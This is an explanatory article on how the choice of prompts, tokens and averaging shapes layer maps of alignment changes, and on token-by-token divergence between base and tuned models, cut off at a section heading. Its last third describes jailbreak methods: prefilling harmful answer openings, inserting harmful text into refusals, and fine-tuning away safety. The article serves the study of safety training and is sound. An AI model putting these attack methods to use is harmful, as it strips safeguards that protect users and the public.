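# How the choice of prompts and tokens affects where alignment changes appear inside a language model

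## What it means to locate an alignment change in a model

Developers build most chat assistants in two steps. They first train a language model on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. They then train the same network further on conversations, human preferences between answers, or examples of refusing dangerous requests. The result is a tuned model, a term that covers models produced by instruction tuning, preference training, safety training or any other fine-tuning.

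The tuned model starts from the base model's weights and normally keeps the same architecture, so researchers can compare the two to find where they differ. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) call this model diffing, the study of how fine-tuning changes a model's representations and internal algorithms. Fine-tuning takes far less computation than pretraining, so they expect its changes to be limited in scope and easier to understand than a whole model. Locating the changes reliably would also have practical uses. If safety training changed only a few layers, an auditor could monitor those layers, and a developer could try to protect them during later fine-tuning.

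Many such comparisons produce a layer map, a curve or table that shows how much the tuned model differs from the base model at each layer, or how much each layer matters to the changed behaviour. The map depends on the text researchers feed to the models and the tokens at which they measure.

### Layers, tokens and the grid of hidden states

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, turns each token into a vector and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write $h_i^{(l)}$ for the vector of token $i$ after layer $l$, and describe one layer's work as an addition:

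$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

The term $a_i^{(l)}$ comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens. The term $m_i^{(l)}$ comes from a feed-forward network (an MLP), which works on one token at a time. The vector $h_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state, which many papers call the residual-stream activation because each layer adds to a running sum.

Meng and colleagues picture the hidden states as a grid, with layers along one side and tokens along the other. A prompt of 40 tokens in a model of 32 layers fills 1,280 cells, and each cell holds a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Given the same text, the base and tuned models produce grids of the same size, so each cell in one corresponds to a cell in the other. The model predicts the next token directly from the cell at the last layer and last token. The other cells can affect that prediction only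 by influencing this final cell.

At every layer, those connections let a token draw on itself and the tokens before it, but not on the tokens after it. This restriction is called causal attention or causal masking. *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026) states formally that the hidden state at position $t$ depends only on tokens 1 to $t$. Changing token 20 of a prompt may therefore change the columns of the grid from 20 onward, but columns 1 to 19 stay exactly the same at every layer.

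### One request in a chat template

A tuned model normally receives more than the user's words, because software wraps the conversation in a chat template, a set of fixed markers that show who is speaking. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* stresses that the chat is still only a sequence of tokens for the model to continue. Meta's *Llama 3.1*, the official prompt description for that model family, works through the request "What is the capital of France?". The table follows this example from left to right, with the markers described in words and the opening of a possible answer added.

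| What stands in the text | Region | What its hidden states can carry about the request |
|---|---|---|
| A start-of-text marker; a header with the role "system"; a system message with two dates and "You are a helpful assistant"; an end-of-turn marker; a header with the role "user" | Template tokens before the user's text | Nothing |
| What is the capital of France? | User-text tokens | As much as the model has read so far |
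| An end-of-turn marker; a header with the role "assistant" | Template tokens after the user's text | The whole request |
| "The", "capital", "of" and so on | Response tokens, numbered from the first | The whole request and the answer so far |

A header here consists of an opening marker, the name of the role and a closing marker. The system message is ordinary text, but it counts here as part of the template's opening because it comes before the request and often stays the same from prompt to prompt. The user's question takes up about seven tokens, with more than thirty before it and about five after it.

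Causal attention explains the "Nothing" in the table. The opening tokens come before the request, so their hidden states are identical whether the user asks about France or about explosives. For this reason, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) leave the opening out of their analysis in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* and concentrate on the closing part, which they call the template region. The base and tuned models may still differ a good deal at the opening tokens, since only the tuned model was trained on conversations in this format. But that difference is the same for every request, so it cannot reflect how either model handles a harmful one.

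The template tokens after the user's text are the same in every prompt, but their hidden states vary because attention carries information from the request into them. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a summary of research on how models represent dangerous requests, gives names to two positions that many studies use: the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the entire prompt. Attention gives both positions access to the whole request. The last token of the instruction can be a question mark, a noun, or something else, but the last token of the prompt is always the same piece of template, which makes it a convenient place to compare requests.

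A model predicts each token from the hidden state at the token before it, so it predicts the first response token from the hidden state at the last template token. A paper on "the first response token" and a paper on "the last prompt token" may therefore describe hidden states at the same position.

Chat templates come with tuned models, and they differ even between models fine-tuned from the same base model. Hugging Face gives the example of two fine-tunes of Mistral-7B. Mistral-7B-Instruct puts the user's text between a pair of instruction markers, and the answer comes directly after the closing marker. Zephyr-7B uses a role marker for each speaker, including one for the assistant just before the answer. If the tokens that open the assistant's turn are missing, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

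Base models have no prompt format, as Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3* notes. For the base version of Llama 3.1, Meta gives only a start-of-text marker followed by plain text. To compare a base model with its tuned version, researchers can give both models the tuned model's format, which includes markers the base model has not learned to use, or give both plain text, which lacks the markers the tuned model was trained with. They can also give each model its own format, but then the columns of the two grids no longer match one to one.

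### The main measures of change

The simplest measure is the size of the weight change. Each layer contains several weight matrices, and researchers subtract the base model's matrix from the tuned model's. *Reuse or Relearn?* (2026) sets out the usual form:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{base}}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{\text{base}} \rVert_F}$$

The subscript $F$ marks the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) computes the same ratio for each layer directly from the stored files, producing a layer map.

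This calculation needs no probe input, meaning text fed to the models in order to take a measurement. The other measures below all need one. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, regard the independence from text as the great advantage of working with weights, because a method based on hidden states can detect only behaviour that shows up in the chosen dataset. Their own algebra also shows the limit of the weight change as a map of behaviour. If a matrix receives the input vector $a$, the change in its output is

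$$W_{\text{tuned}}\,a - W_{\text{base}}\,a = \Delta W\,a$$

The same weight update $\Delta W$ can have a large effect on a token whose vector points along the directions that the update acts on most strongly, and almost none on another token. A large weight change in layer 20 after training therefore doesn't show which tokens it affects, or in which texts.

A calculation that uses no text still depends on the choice of measure. Some studies describe the shape of $\Delta W$ by its rank, roughly the number of independent directions it uses. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, found that two measures of rank gave opposite impressions of the same update. A simple count of directions put an instruction-tuning update at 97% of the maximum, close to the 99.6% for random noise. Stable rank, which gives most weight to the strongest direction, was 4.5 times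 lower for that update than for noise. Training on Wikipedia articles produced an update of much the same shape, so shape alone does not identify a change as alignment.

Similarity of hidden states compares partner cells in the two grids. It is commonly measured by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Another measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Usama and Chang (2026) apply layer by layer in *The System Prompt Illusion*. CKA compares two whole sets of hidden states and scores how far examples that lie close together in one set also lie close together in the other. When each example is a whole prompt, its token vectors must first be reduced to one, usually by taking their mean or using only the last token's vector. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*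 (2026) reports results for both methods.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from hidden states, such as whether a request is harmful. It is unrelated to a probe input. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) use an especially simple version. They subtract the average hidden state for false statements from the average for true ones and treat the resulting vector as a direction for truthfulness, which they can then compare between the base and tuned models. A successful probe shows that the information is present in a cell, but as *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) points out, it does not prove that the information causes the answer.

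Activation patching tests for a cause by intervention. Leong and colleagues illustrate it with the requests "How to make a bomb" and "How to read a book". The researcher runs the model on the harmless request and stores its hidden states, then runs it on the harmful one, replaces the state in a chosen cell with the stored one, and lets the rest of the computation continue. The result is the change in some output $m$, here the probability that the model complies:

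$$\mathrm{IE} = m\left(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \mathrm{do}(r = r_{\text{patch}})\right) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

In this formula, $x_{\text{clean}}$ is the request under test, $r$ is the chosen hidden state, $r_{\text{patch}}$ is its replacement, and IE stands for indirect effect. The replacement can also come from another model. Du and colleagues transfer states from the base model into the tuned one (forward patching) and from the tuned model into the base one (backward patching). As the addition formula above shows, a hidden state is a running sum, so a patch at layer 15 includes everything that layers 1 to 15 have added at that token. A strong effect there shows that the relevant information is present by layer 15, but it may have come from an earlier layer.

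KL divergence (for Kullback–Leibler) leaves the hidden states aside and compares the two models' predictions. With $x$ for the prompt and $y_{<k}$ for the response tokens before the $k$-th, the divergence at response token $k$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(k) = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{tuned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

where $\pi$ is a model's probability for a token and the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two models make identical predictions, and it grows as the tuned model favours tokens that the base model thinks unlikely. The order of the models matters. Suppose that only two tokens are possible, and that the tuned model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 where the base model gives 0.5 to each. The divergence is then about 0.37 with natural logarithms, and about 0.51 with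 the models exchanged.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, use the divergence in this token-by-token form, and *SAVeR²* (2026) writes out the average over many examples separately for each $k$. The result is a curve over token positions. It has no layer axis because the divergence compares only the models' final outputs. The curve also depends on the answer $y$ that both models read, since a refusal and a compliant answer give them different contexts from the first words on.

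### One axis for data that have three

Let $D(l, i, x)$ stand for any of the measures that work on hidden states, taken at layer $l$, token position $i$ and input $x$. The data then have at least three axes, and a layer map has one. To draw the map, researchers must average the other two away or fix them by choice. For a measure taken cell by cell, both procedures fit one formula:

$$M(l) = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \sum_{i} w_i(x)\, D(l, i, x)$$

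Here $X$ is the set of probe inputs, and the position weighting is given by the weights $w_i(x)$, which add up to 1 within each input. Equal weights give the mean over all tokens. A weight of 1 on the final prompt token and 0 elsewhere gives a last-token map. In the France prompt, equal weights would put most of the total weight on tokens whose hidden states contain nothing about France.

Alignment changes concentrate at certain tokens and can appear in different layers at different tokens. Weighting the tokens differently or choosing other texts can therefore shift the peak of the measured change to another layer, even though the models being compared stay the same. The peak would stay in place if the curve of change over layers had the same shape for every token and text and differed only in height. A statement such as "safety training acts in layers 10 to 15" is incomplete unless it specifies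 the tokens and texts.

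## How averaging over tokens can move the peak of a layer map

With a single weight $w(x,i)$ in place of $w_i(x)/|X|$, the formula for a layer map becomes

$$M(l) = \sum_{x}\sum_{i} w(x,i)\, D(l,i,x)$$

and the weights add up to 1 over all tokens of all inputs. Each pair of a text $x$ and a token $i$ picks out one column of the grid of hidden states, and each column has its own curve of change over the layers. The map is a weighted average of these curves.

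### When the weighting makes no difference

Suppose that the measured difference is a product of two factors, where $f$ depends only on the layer and $g$ only on the token and the text:

$$D(l,i,x) = f(l)\,g(i,x) \quad\Rightarrow\quad M(l) = f(l)\sum_{x}\sum_{i} w(x,i)\,g(i,x)$$

The double sum does not depend on $l$, so it is the same number at every layer. As long as that number is positive, changing the weights rescales the curve without changing its shape or moving its peak. A difference of this kind is called separable. If the difference is not separable, at least two columns have curves of different shapes, and moving weight from one to the other changes the shape of the map.

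The location of the peak is slightly less sensitive to the choice of weighting than the shape of the curve is. Because a researcher may put all the weight on a single token's column, the peak stays at the same layer under every weighting only if all columns peak at that layer. Separability guarantees that they do, but columns with differently shaped curves can also share a peak. We can't tell from the average alone whether they do.

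When the difference is not separable, layer and position interact, so the effect of depth depends on the token. For example, going from layer 10 to layer 20 might raise the difference at one token and lower it at another. A crossing interaction like this can move the peak.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. The prompt has five template tokens and some user-text tokens. Template tokens differ most between the base and tuned models in the middle layers, while user-text tokens differ most in the late layers. The last two columns give the plain average over all tokens for a long request and a short one.

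| Layers | Each template token | Each user-text token | Average with 95 user-text tokens | Average with 5 user-text tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Middle | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Late | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.395 | 0.35 |

For the long request, the middle value is (5 × 0.9 + 95 × 0.1) / 100 = 0.14, and the map peaks late. For the short request, it peaks in the middle, as it does when a researcher looks only at the template tokens. The two models and the change at each kind of token are the same for both requests, so only the prompt length moves the peak.

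If $s$ is the share of template tokens, the middle value is $0.1 + 0.8s$ and the late value is $0.4 - 0.1s$. They are equal when $s$ is one third, which happens when the request has ten user-text tokens. The peak is in the middle for shorter requests and late for longer ones.

When prompts differ in length, the layer map also depends on how the tokens are averaged. Suppose one prompt has 100 tokens, 95 of them user text, and three others have 10 tokens each, 5 of them user text. Averaging within each prompt and then across the four prompts gives 0.41 for the middle layers and 0.36 for the late ones, so the peak is in the middle layers. Averaging all 130 tokens together gives 0.22 and 0.38, which moves the peak to the late layers, because 100 of those tokens come from the long prompt. A paper could describe either procedure as "the mean over tokens".

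### Why depth and position interact in a transformer

Separability is unlikely because of how a transformer moves information. Before the first layer, a token's vector reflects only that token and perhaps its place in the text, so the model has to start processing a word at that word's own position. Attention then carries the results towards the last position. The same information therefore tends to matter in lower layers at the word itself and in higher layers at the end of the prompt.

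Research on factual recall shows this pattern. Meng and colleagues corrupted the subject of a factual statement, then restored single hidden states to see which ones brought back the right answer. The states that did were typically at the subject's last token, across a range of layers. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) summarises related work in which information about the subject moves to the final token from the middle and upper layers, while information from the other words moves out of their token positions in early layers.

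Pola and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, traced the same movement for instructions. They built pairs of prompts that differ only in the key words of the instruction. In one task, the prompt lists two fields, such as "glyph: sigma" and "fruit: orange", and asks for the value of one. Changing the requested field from "glyph" to "fruit" changes the correct answer from "sigma" to "orange". Another task asks which of two people wanted to go to a particular place, and a third asks for the first or last letter of a word. Two-step versions chain two tasks, so the model needs the first answer to find the second.

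They ran activation patching on three tuned Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They replaced the hidden states at the instruction's keyword with those from the partner prompt, one layer at a time, and recorded the flip rate, the share of prompts whose answer switched to the partner prompt's answer. They then fitted a step with a single break to each curve of flip rate by layer and called the layer at the break the onset.

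At the keyword, the flip rate was high from the earliest layers up to the onset and then fell to nearly zero. The depth of the onset varied by task and model, but it was not systematically deeper for the two-step tasks. When Pola and Balasubramanian patched the last token of the prompt in the 8-billion-parameter model, the flip rate was instead nearly zero before the onset and rose after it. As a control, they patched tokens from the part of the prompt that both versions share, and no answer flipped. This result was almost guaranteed, because the shared content comes before the keyword in their prompts, so causal attention makes its hidden states identical in the two versions.

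The architecture also fixes the ends of both curves. Before the first layer, the two prompts differ only in the keyword's vectors, so replacing those amounts to running the other prompt. After the last layer, the prediction depends only on the last token's vector. It is therefore odd that flip rates peaked lower at the last token than at the keyword. Pola and Balasubramanian attribute this to a weaker, compressed signal. Beyond what the architecture determines, the experiment shows the depth at which the effect moves from the keyword to the last token, and that this shift is fairly sharp.

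Pola and Balasubramanian interpret the onset as the point where the model switches from reading the instruction to carrying it out. The data fit a simpler description equally well, which is that the necessary information from the keyword has reached later tokens by that layer. On either interpretation, the layers that matter for the instruction are the lower ones at the keyword and the higher ones at the last token. The prompts were short and artificial, with one-word answers, and the study included no base models. It therefore shows how an instruction moves through a tuned model, but not what the tuning changed.

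In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) found that the effect of a change made by training depended on both layer and token position. The models judged whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. For two of them, the developers had released checkpoints from successive stages of training, and Laubrock swapped hidden states between these checkpoints. From mid-depth upward, swapping the states at the tokens after the text transferred the change in the answers, but swapping the states at the text itself did not. Below mid-depth, the text's own states contributed in one of the two models.

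### How far the peak moves in practice

Probe scores, a different kind of layer curve, suggest how large the shift could be. In *Reading Between the Layers*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) trained probes at every layer of 25 models and recorded which layer scored best. For one family of sentence-embedding models on classification tasks, the best layer was at a median depth of 0.08, close to the bottom of the network, when the probe received the average of all token vectors, and at 0.83 when it received the last token's vector. Another family, trained to fill in missing stretches of text, peaked at 0.08 with both methods.

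The shift is large partly because the curves are flat. In two thirds of the last-token cases, a layer in the first third of the network came within one percentage point of the best score, so a tiny difference in score could move the peak by many layers. The models are small, with at most 581 million parameters, and the scores measure how well a probe can read something like topic or sentiment from one model, not how a tuned model differs from its base model.

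*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) reports a result that seems to conflict with this. It compares 19 ways of reducing a passage to one vector, for 17 concepts in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The scores ranked in almost the same order at each of three candidate layers per model, with rank correlations between 0.961 and 0.990. A strong interaction between layer and pooling method should have disturbed that order, but the ranking also reflects differences between concepts. Every competitive method detected some concepts easily, while other concepts stayed near chance, and these differences alone would keep the order stable. Almost all the passages were also 300 to 500 tokens long, so the benchmark could not show the effect of prompt length in the invented example.

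### Tokens with very large activations

A token can dominate a layer map even when it has little weight in the average, because some hidden states are far larger than others. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a handful of numbers in the hidden states can be thousands of times larger than the rest. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest was about 2,000 and the median was about 0.2. These massive activations appeared abruptly at layer 2 and stayed nearly constant until layer 30. They occurred at the first token and at the first full stop or newline. In LLaMA2-13B, they occurred only at the first token.

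The values of massive activations hardly depend on the text. When Sun and colleagues set them to their averages, performance stayed the same, but setting them to zero ruined it. They conclude that these activations act as fixed biases essential to the model. The tuned model, LLaMA2-7B-Chat, has them at the same kinds of token as its base model.

The effect on a comparison depends on the measure and on whether the averaging comes before or after the comparison. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the first token's vector has length 3,000 and each of 99 other vectors has length 20. If a researcher averages the vectors before comparing the models, the first token contributes 30 to the average. The others together contribute at most 19.8, and usually much less, because they point in different directions and partly cancel. Cosine similarity between the averages will be high as long as the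 two models share the first vector, even if training changed the other tokens' vectors a lot.

The size of the difference between two hidden states has the opposite fault, because it exaggerates small changes in the first token. A 1% change in the length of the first token's vector has size 30, which is more than the 28 produced by turning an ordinary token's vector through a right angle. If the other tokens change little, the map can show a plateau from the layer where the massive activation appears to the layer where it fades, even though the first token contains nothing about the request. Computing cosine similarity for each token before averaging avoids both problems, because every token then counts for one hundredth of the average.

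Prompt length also affects the average. The first vector contributes 150 to the average of a 20-token prompt but only 30 to that of a 100-token prompt. When prompts vary in length, their averaged vectors may therefore differ mainly because of length, in both the base and tuned models. CKA would then score the two models as similar because of prompt length rather than what they represent.

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) reports this problem in comparisons of word pairs. Averaging over all tokens gave a cosine similarity of about 1.000 for practically any pair, even random ones, until the analysis left out the first token. Leaving it out did not fix every measure. In a comparison of two different architectures, CKA was about 0.81 for untrained networks and only about 0.014 for trained ones, which Cárdenas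 Piepereit attributes to very large values in a few dimensions of the vectors. A measure that uses only the ranking of nearest neighbours showed the trained networks as more alike, as expected.

One token can even produce the main feature of a layer curve. Researchers had noticed that a text's hidden states become much less varied in the middle layers, as measured by an entropy that is low when a few directions dominate. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* that a single huge vector is enough to cause this drop in entropy. Let $c$ be the squared length of the first token's vector divided by the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The strongest direction then accounts for at least $c/(c+1)$ of the total squared length. With the invented lengths above, $c$ is about 227, so the share is over 99.5% whatever the other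 99 tokens contain.

They confirmed the cause by removing what the first layer's feed-forward network adds to the start-of-text marker in LLaMA3 8B. The entropy, which normally drops to 0.02 bits, then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, traced massive activations to a single layer in each model they examined, such as layer 7 in Qwen3-4B. After that layer, the affected hidden state stays much the same across layers and inputs.

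Whether the problem arises can depend on input formatting. According to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B show massive activations only when the input begins with the start-of-text marker. If only one of the two models in a comparison received this marker, only that model's grid would have a column of very large values.

### Which weighting is right

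Averaging over all tokens is defensible when the question is which layers fine-tuning altered most in operation, because a deployed model processes every token of every conversation. The relevant quantity is then an expected value over those conversations. This average is still meaningful when the pattern of change across layers varies with token position, but its weights must match actual use, including the usual prompt lengths, the template and the share of response tokens. *The Convergence Gap* (2026) takes a similar approach, comparing six base models with their tuned versions through layer curves that aggregate between 166,000 and 1.38 million token steps for each model.

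The choice of text matters as much as the choice of tokens. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compares the base and tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B. Their hidden states were similar at corresponding depths throughout the network on ordinary web text, but much less similar in the later layers on prompts that test instruction following. Averaging over web text would therefore have hidden the change that users of the tuned model encounter.

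Looking only at selected tokens can also miss a layer whose small effects add up across many tokens. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), layer 18 had no visible effect when the researchers patched single tokens near the end of the prompt, but it was a major contributor when they patched all 34 positions at once.

People usually use a claim like "safety training acts in the middle layers" to describe a mechanism, and a mechanism should not move because a user writes a longer message. This is an argument for measuring at fixed token positions instead of averaging over all tokens. An average can even peak in layers where no single token does. Suppose one token has differences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0 in the early, middle and late layers, and another has 0, 0.6 and 0.9. Their averages are 0.45, 0.6 and 0.45, so the map peaks in the middle layers, although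 one token changes most in the early layers and the other in the late ones.

Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured how summing over positions distorts a related task, ranking the connections between components of GPT-2 small by their importance for a task. Positive and negative scores at different tokens can cancel in the sum. The top 1% of connections differed by 17.1% between a ranking that allows cancellation and one that prevents it, compared with 3.9% when the same method was applied to different subsets of the data. Summing also favours connections with small effects at many tokens over those with a large effect at one token. This bias changed 17.5% of the top 1%, compared with 3.6% for the control. It can also affect measures that are never negative, such as the size of a difference vector or KL divergence, although cancellation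 cannot.

The loss is sometimes small. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that, across five models, cancellation across positions removed only 7 to 13% of the total importance. Comparisons between groups of inputs gave nearly the same results whether or not positions were kept separate. But the analysis covered only five positions, so there was little chance for a long stretch of text to outweigh a few special tokens.

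Comparing tokens at fixed positions is difficult because real prompts do not line up. The twelfth token may be a verb in one request and a comma in the next. Haklay and colleagues solve this by grouping tokens by role, so that "war" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. The regions of a chat template also provide coarse roles. Counting from the start of the text can also work. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) averages the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations separately at each of the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts. At the middle layer, these differences revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. A plain average over a 1,000-token text would have given those five tokens a combined weight of only 0.5%.

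An average weighted by use is the right measure of how much a model changes in total during operation. There is a stronger case for using fixed positions or roles to support a claim about where alignment training made its changes. This also preserves more information, because the average for any pattern of use can be calculated from a separate layer curve for each region of the prompt and each region's share of the tokens. In the invented example, the ten-token point at which the peak switches can be calculated from the region curves, but not from the long request's averages of 0.14 and 0.395 alone.

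## Comparing next-token predictions position by position

Researchers measure how unevenly fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour along an answer by computing the KL divergence between the base and tuned models' predictions at each response token $k$ and averaging it over many prompts. Both models read the same prompt and the same partial answer. If each model wrote its own answer, one different word near the start could make the rest of the answers differ, and there would be no shared context in which to compare predictions at token $k$.

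The comparison requires a fixed answer, which can be a harmful one that the tuned model would almost never write, a refusal that the tuned model wrote, or whatever the base model wrote.

### The early peak

In an early comparison, *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), Lin and colleagues found that base and aligned models ranked the same token first at most positions in responses to ordinary instructions. Most of the differences were stylistic, such as connecting phrases and disclaimers.

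Qi and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their chat versions on the 330 harmful instructions of HEx-PHI, a safety benchmark that covers 11 kinds of misuse. They used a jailbroken GPT-3.5-Turbo, with its safeguards bypassed, to write a harmful answer to each instruction. In both model families, the divergence on these answers was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Qi and colleagues call this pattern shallow safety alignment and credit Lin and colleagues with noticing similar dynamics. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports a divergence of about 1.8 at early positions and about 0.5 at late ones for a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the same benchmark.

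The first few tokens have a large effect on the rest of the answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to the benchmark with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When Qi and colleagues started the base models' answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma-7B, without any further training. The base models could already continue a refusal once it had begun. When the researchers instead started the chat models' answers with the opening of a harmful one, the share of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50% as the opening grew longer.

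Qi and colleagues conclude that the KL divergence from alignment is concentrated in the first few tokens. This describes the divergence per token better than the total. If Bach and colleagues' early value held for the first ten tokens of an answer and their late value for the remaining 290, the first ten would contribute 18 out of a total of 163, or 11%.

The sum over positions also has a simple meaning only when the tuned model wrote the answers. In that case, the chain rule of probability gives

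$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{tuned}}} \sum_k D_{\mathrm{KL}}(k)$$

so the divergences at single tokens add up to the total difference between the two models' distributions over whole answers. On harmful answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo they do not. The curve then shows how the models differ on a path that the tuned model rarely takes by itself. This is still useful for studying attacks that force the model onto that path.

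### Why training might leave later tokens alone

Qi and colleagues use the training data to explain why alignment changes next-token predictions little in harmful continuations. People do not normally write examples in which an assistant starts to give dangerous instructions and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, where the model is rewarded for its own answers, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never reaches a harmful continuation, so it receives hardly any penalty for one. This does not explain what happens at the later tokens of refusals, which the training data do contain.

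Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer an explanation that covers both. They assume that the base model becomes nearly certain of each next token once an answer is under way. Formally, for every $\epsilon > 0$ there is a position $t_c$ such that

$$p_{\text{base}}(y_{t+1} \mid x, y_{\le t}) > 1 - \epsilon \quad \text{for all } t > t_c$$

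They call this property autoregressive consistency and assume it for both refusals and harmful answers.

The argument starts from the softmax function, which turns a model's scores $z$ (the logits) into probabilities $p$. The effect of the score of token $i$ on the probability of token $j$ is

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\partial p_j}{\partial z_i} = p_j(\delta_{ij} - p_i)$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. If one token has a probability close to 1, every entry of this matrix is close to 0. Lyu and colleagues prove that the squared entries add up to less than $2\epsilon$. If $C$ is an upper limit on how strongly the scores respond to the weights $\theta$, the chain rule then gives

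$$\lVert \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta \rVert \le \lVert A \rVert\, \lVert \nabla_\theta z \rVert < C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the limit is about $0.14\,C$. A small change to the weights therefore hardly affects predictions after $t_c$.

Lyu and colleagues apply this to two training methods. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate written answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In both, the gradient that determines the weight update breaks down into contributions from single tokens, and the contributions after $t_c$ are small. The early tokens therefore largely determine the update. The update leaves the late predictions almost as certain as before, so the same argument applies to the next step. The uncertainty after step $k$ grows according to

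$$\epsilon_{k+1} = \epsilon_k + C\sqrt{2\epsilon_k}\,\eta\,\lVert \nabla L \rVert + \tfrac{B}{2}\,\eta^2 \lVert \nabla L \rVert^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $L$ is the training loss, and $B$ limits the second derivative of the predictions. If the learning rate is low enough for the number of steps, the late predictions stay close to the base model's. This condition limits how far the weights can move in total, so the theorem applies only to fairly gentle training.

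The proof's main weakness is its assumption that the model is nearly certain of the next token. Lyu and colleagues checked this on 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probability that base Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to the next token rose sharply after the opening, but to around 0.5 rather than close to 1. They call this support for a "soft" version of the assumption. The proof gives no guarantee at that level, because with $\epsilon = 0.5$ its limit on the squared entries is 1, while their sum is at most 0.25 for any softmax.

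A weaker form of the argument could still hold. An average of 0.5 may combine nearly certain tokens, such as the end of a stock phrase, with tokens that have several plausible alternatives. Training would then have little effect on the nearly certain tokens, wherever they occur, but could still change the less predictable ones late in an answer.

The theory has other limits. It assumes that training succeeds at the first tokens and shows only that predictions at later ones don't change. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning on the model's own answers, which many developers use for safety training.

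Qi and colleagues measured gradients directly, but during training that removes safety. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the loss, the gradient and the resulting divergence from the original chat model were all largest at the first few tokens. After six training steps, the share of harmful requests that the model answered had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%. Early concentration is therefore not unique to alignment training. This fits the account by Lyu and colleagues, which attributes the concentration to how predictable the text is rather than to whether it is safe.

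Bach and colleagues instead argue that early tokens receive stronger gradients because they influence all later predictions and depend on shorter contexts. On this account, gradients should weaken along the answer in any training that predicts one token after another, whatever the answer contains.

Their data also show a decline on ordinary instructions. They counted the tokens that were more probable under the base model than under the tuned model. On harmful requests with a compliant opening, the count was 45 at the first three positions and 35 from position 15 onward. On ordinary instructions, it fell from 30 to 25. But they compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3, so some of the difference between the models may come from pretraining.

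The first few words of an answer usually determine whether the model helps or refuses, but an attack devised by Lyu and colleagues shows that an attacker can change this later, so the position number is not what matters most. They inserted a short harmful passage at a random point in a refusal and let the model continue. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it then gave harmful answers more than 75% of the time.

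Training against harmful openings does not fully protect a model from harmful tokens placed inside a refusal. Lyu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to return to a refusal after 50 tokens of a harmful answer. Attacks that put 25 harmful tokens at the start then succeeded 3.8% of the time, but those that put them inside a refusal succeeded 18.4% of the time. With ordinary refusal training, the figures were 75.3% and 76.6%.

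### Separating position from the choice to comply

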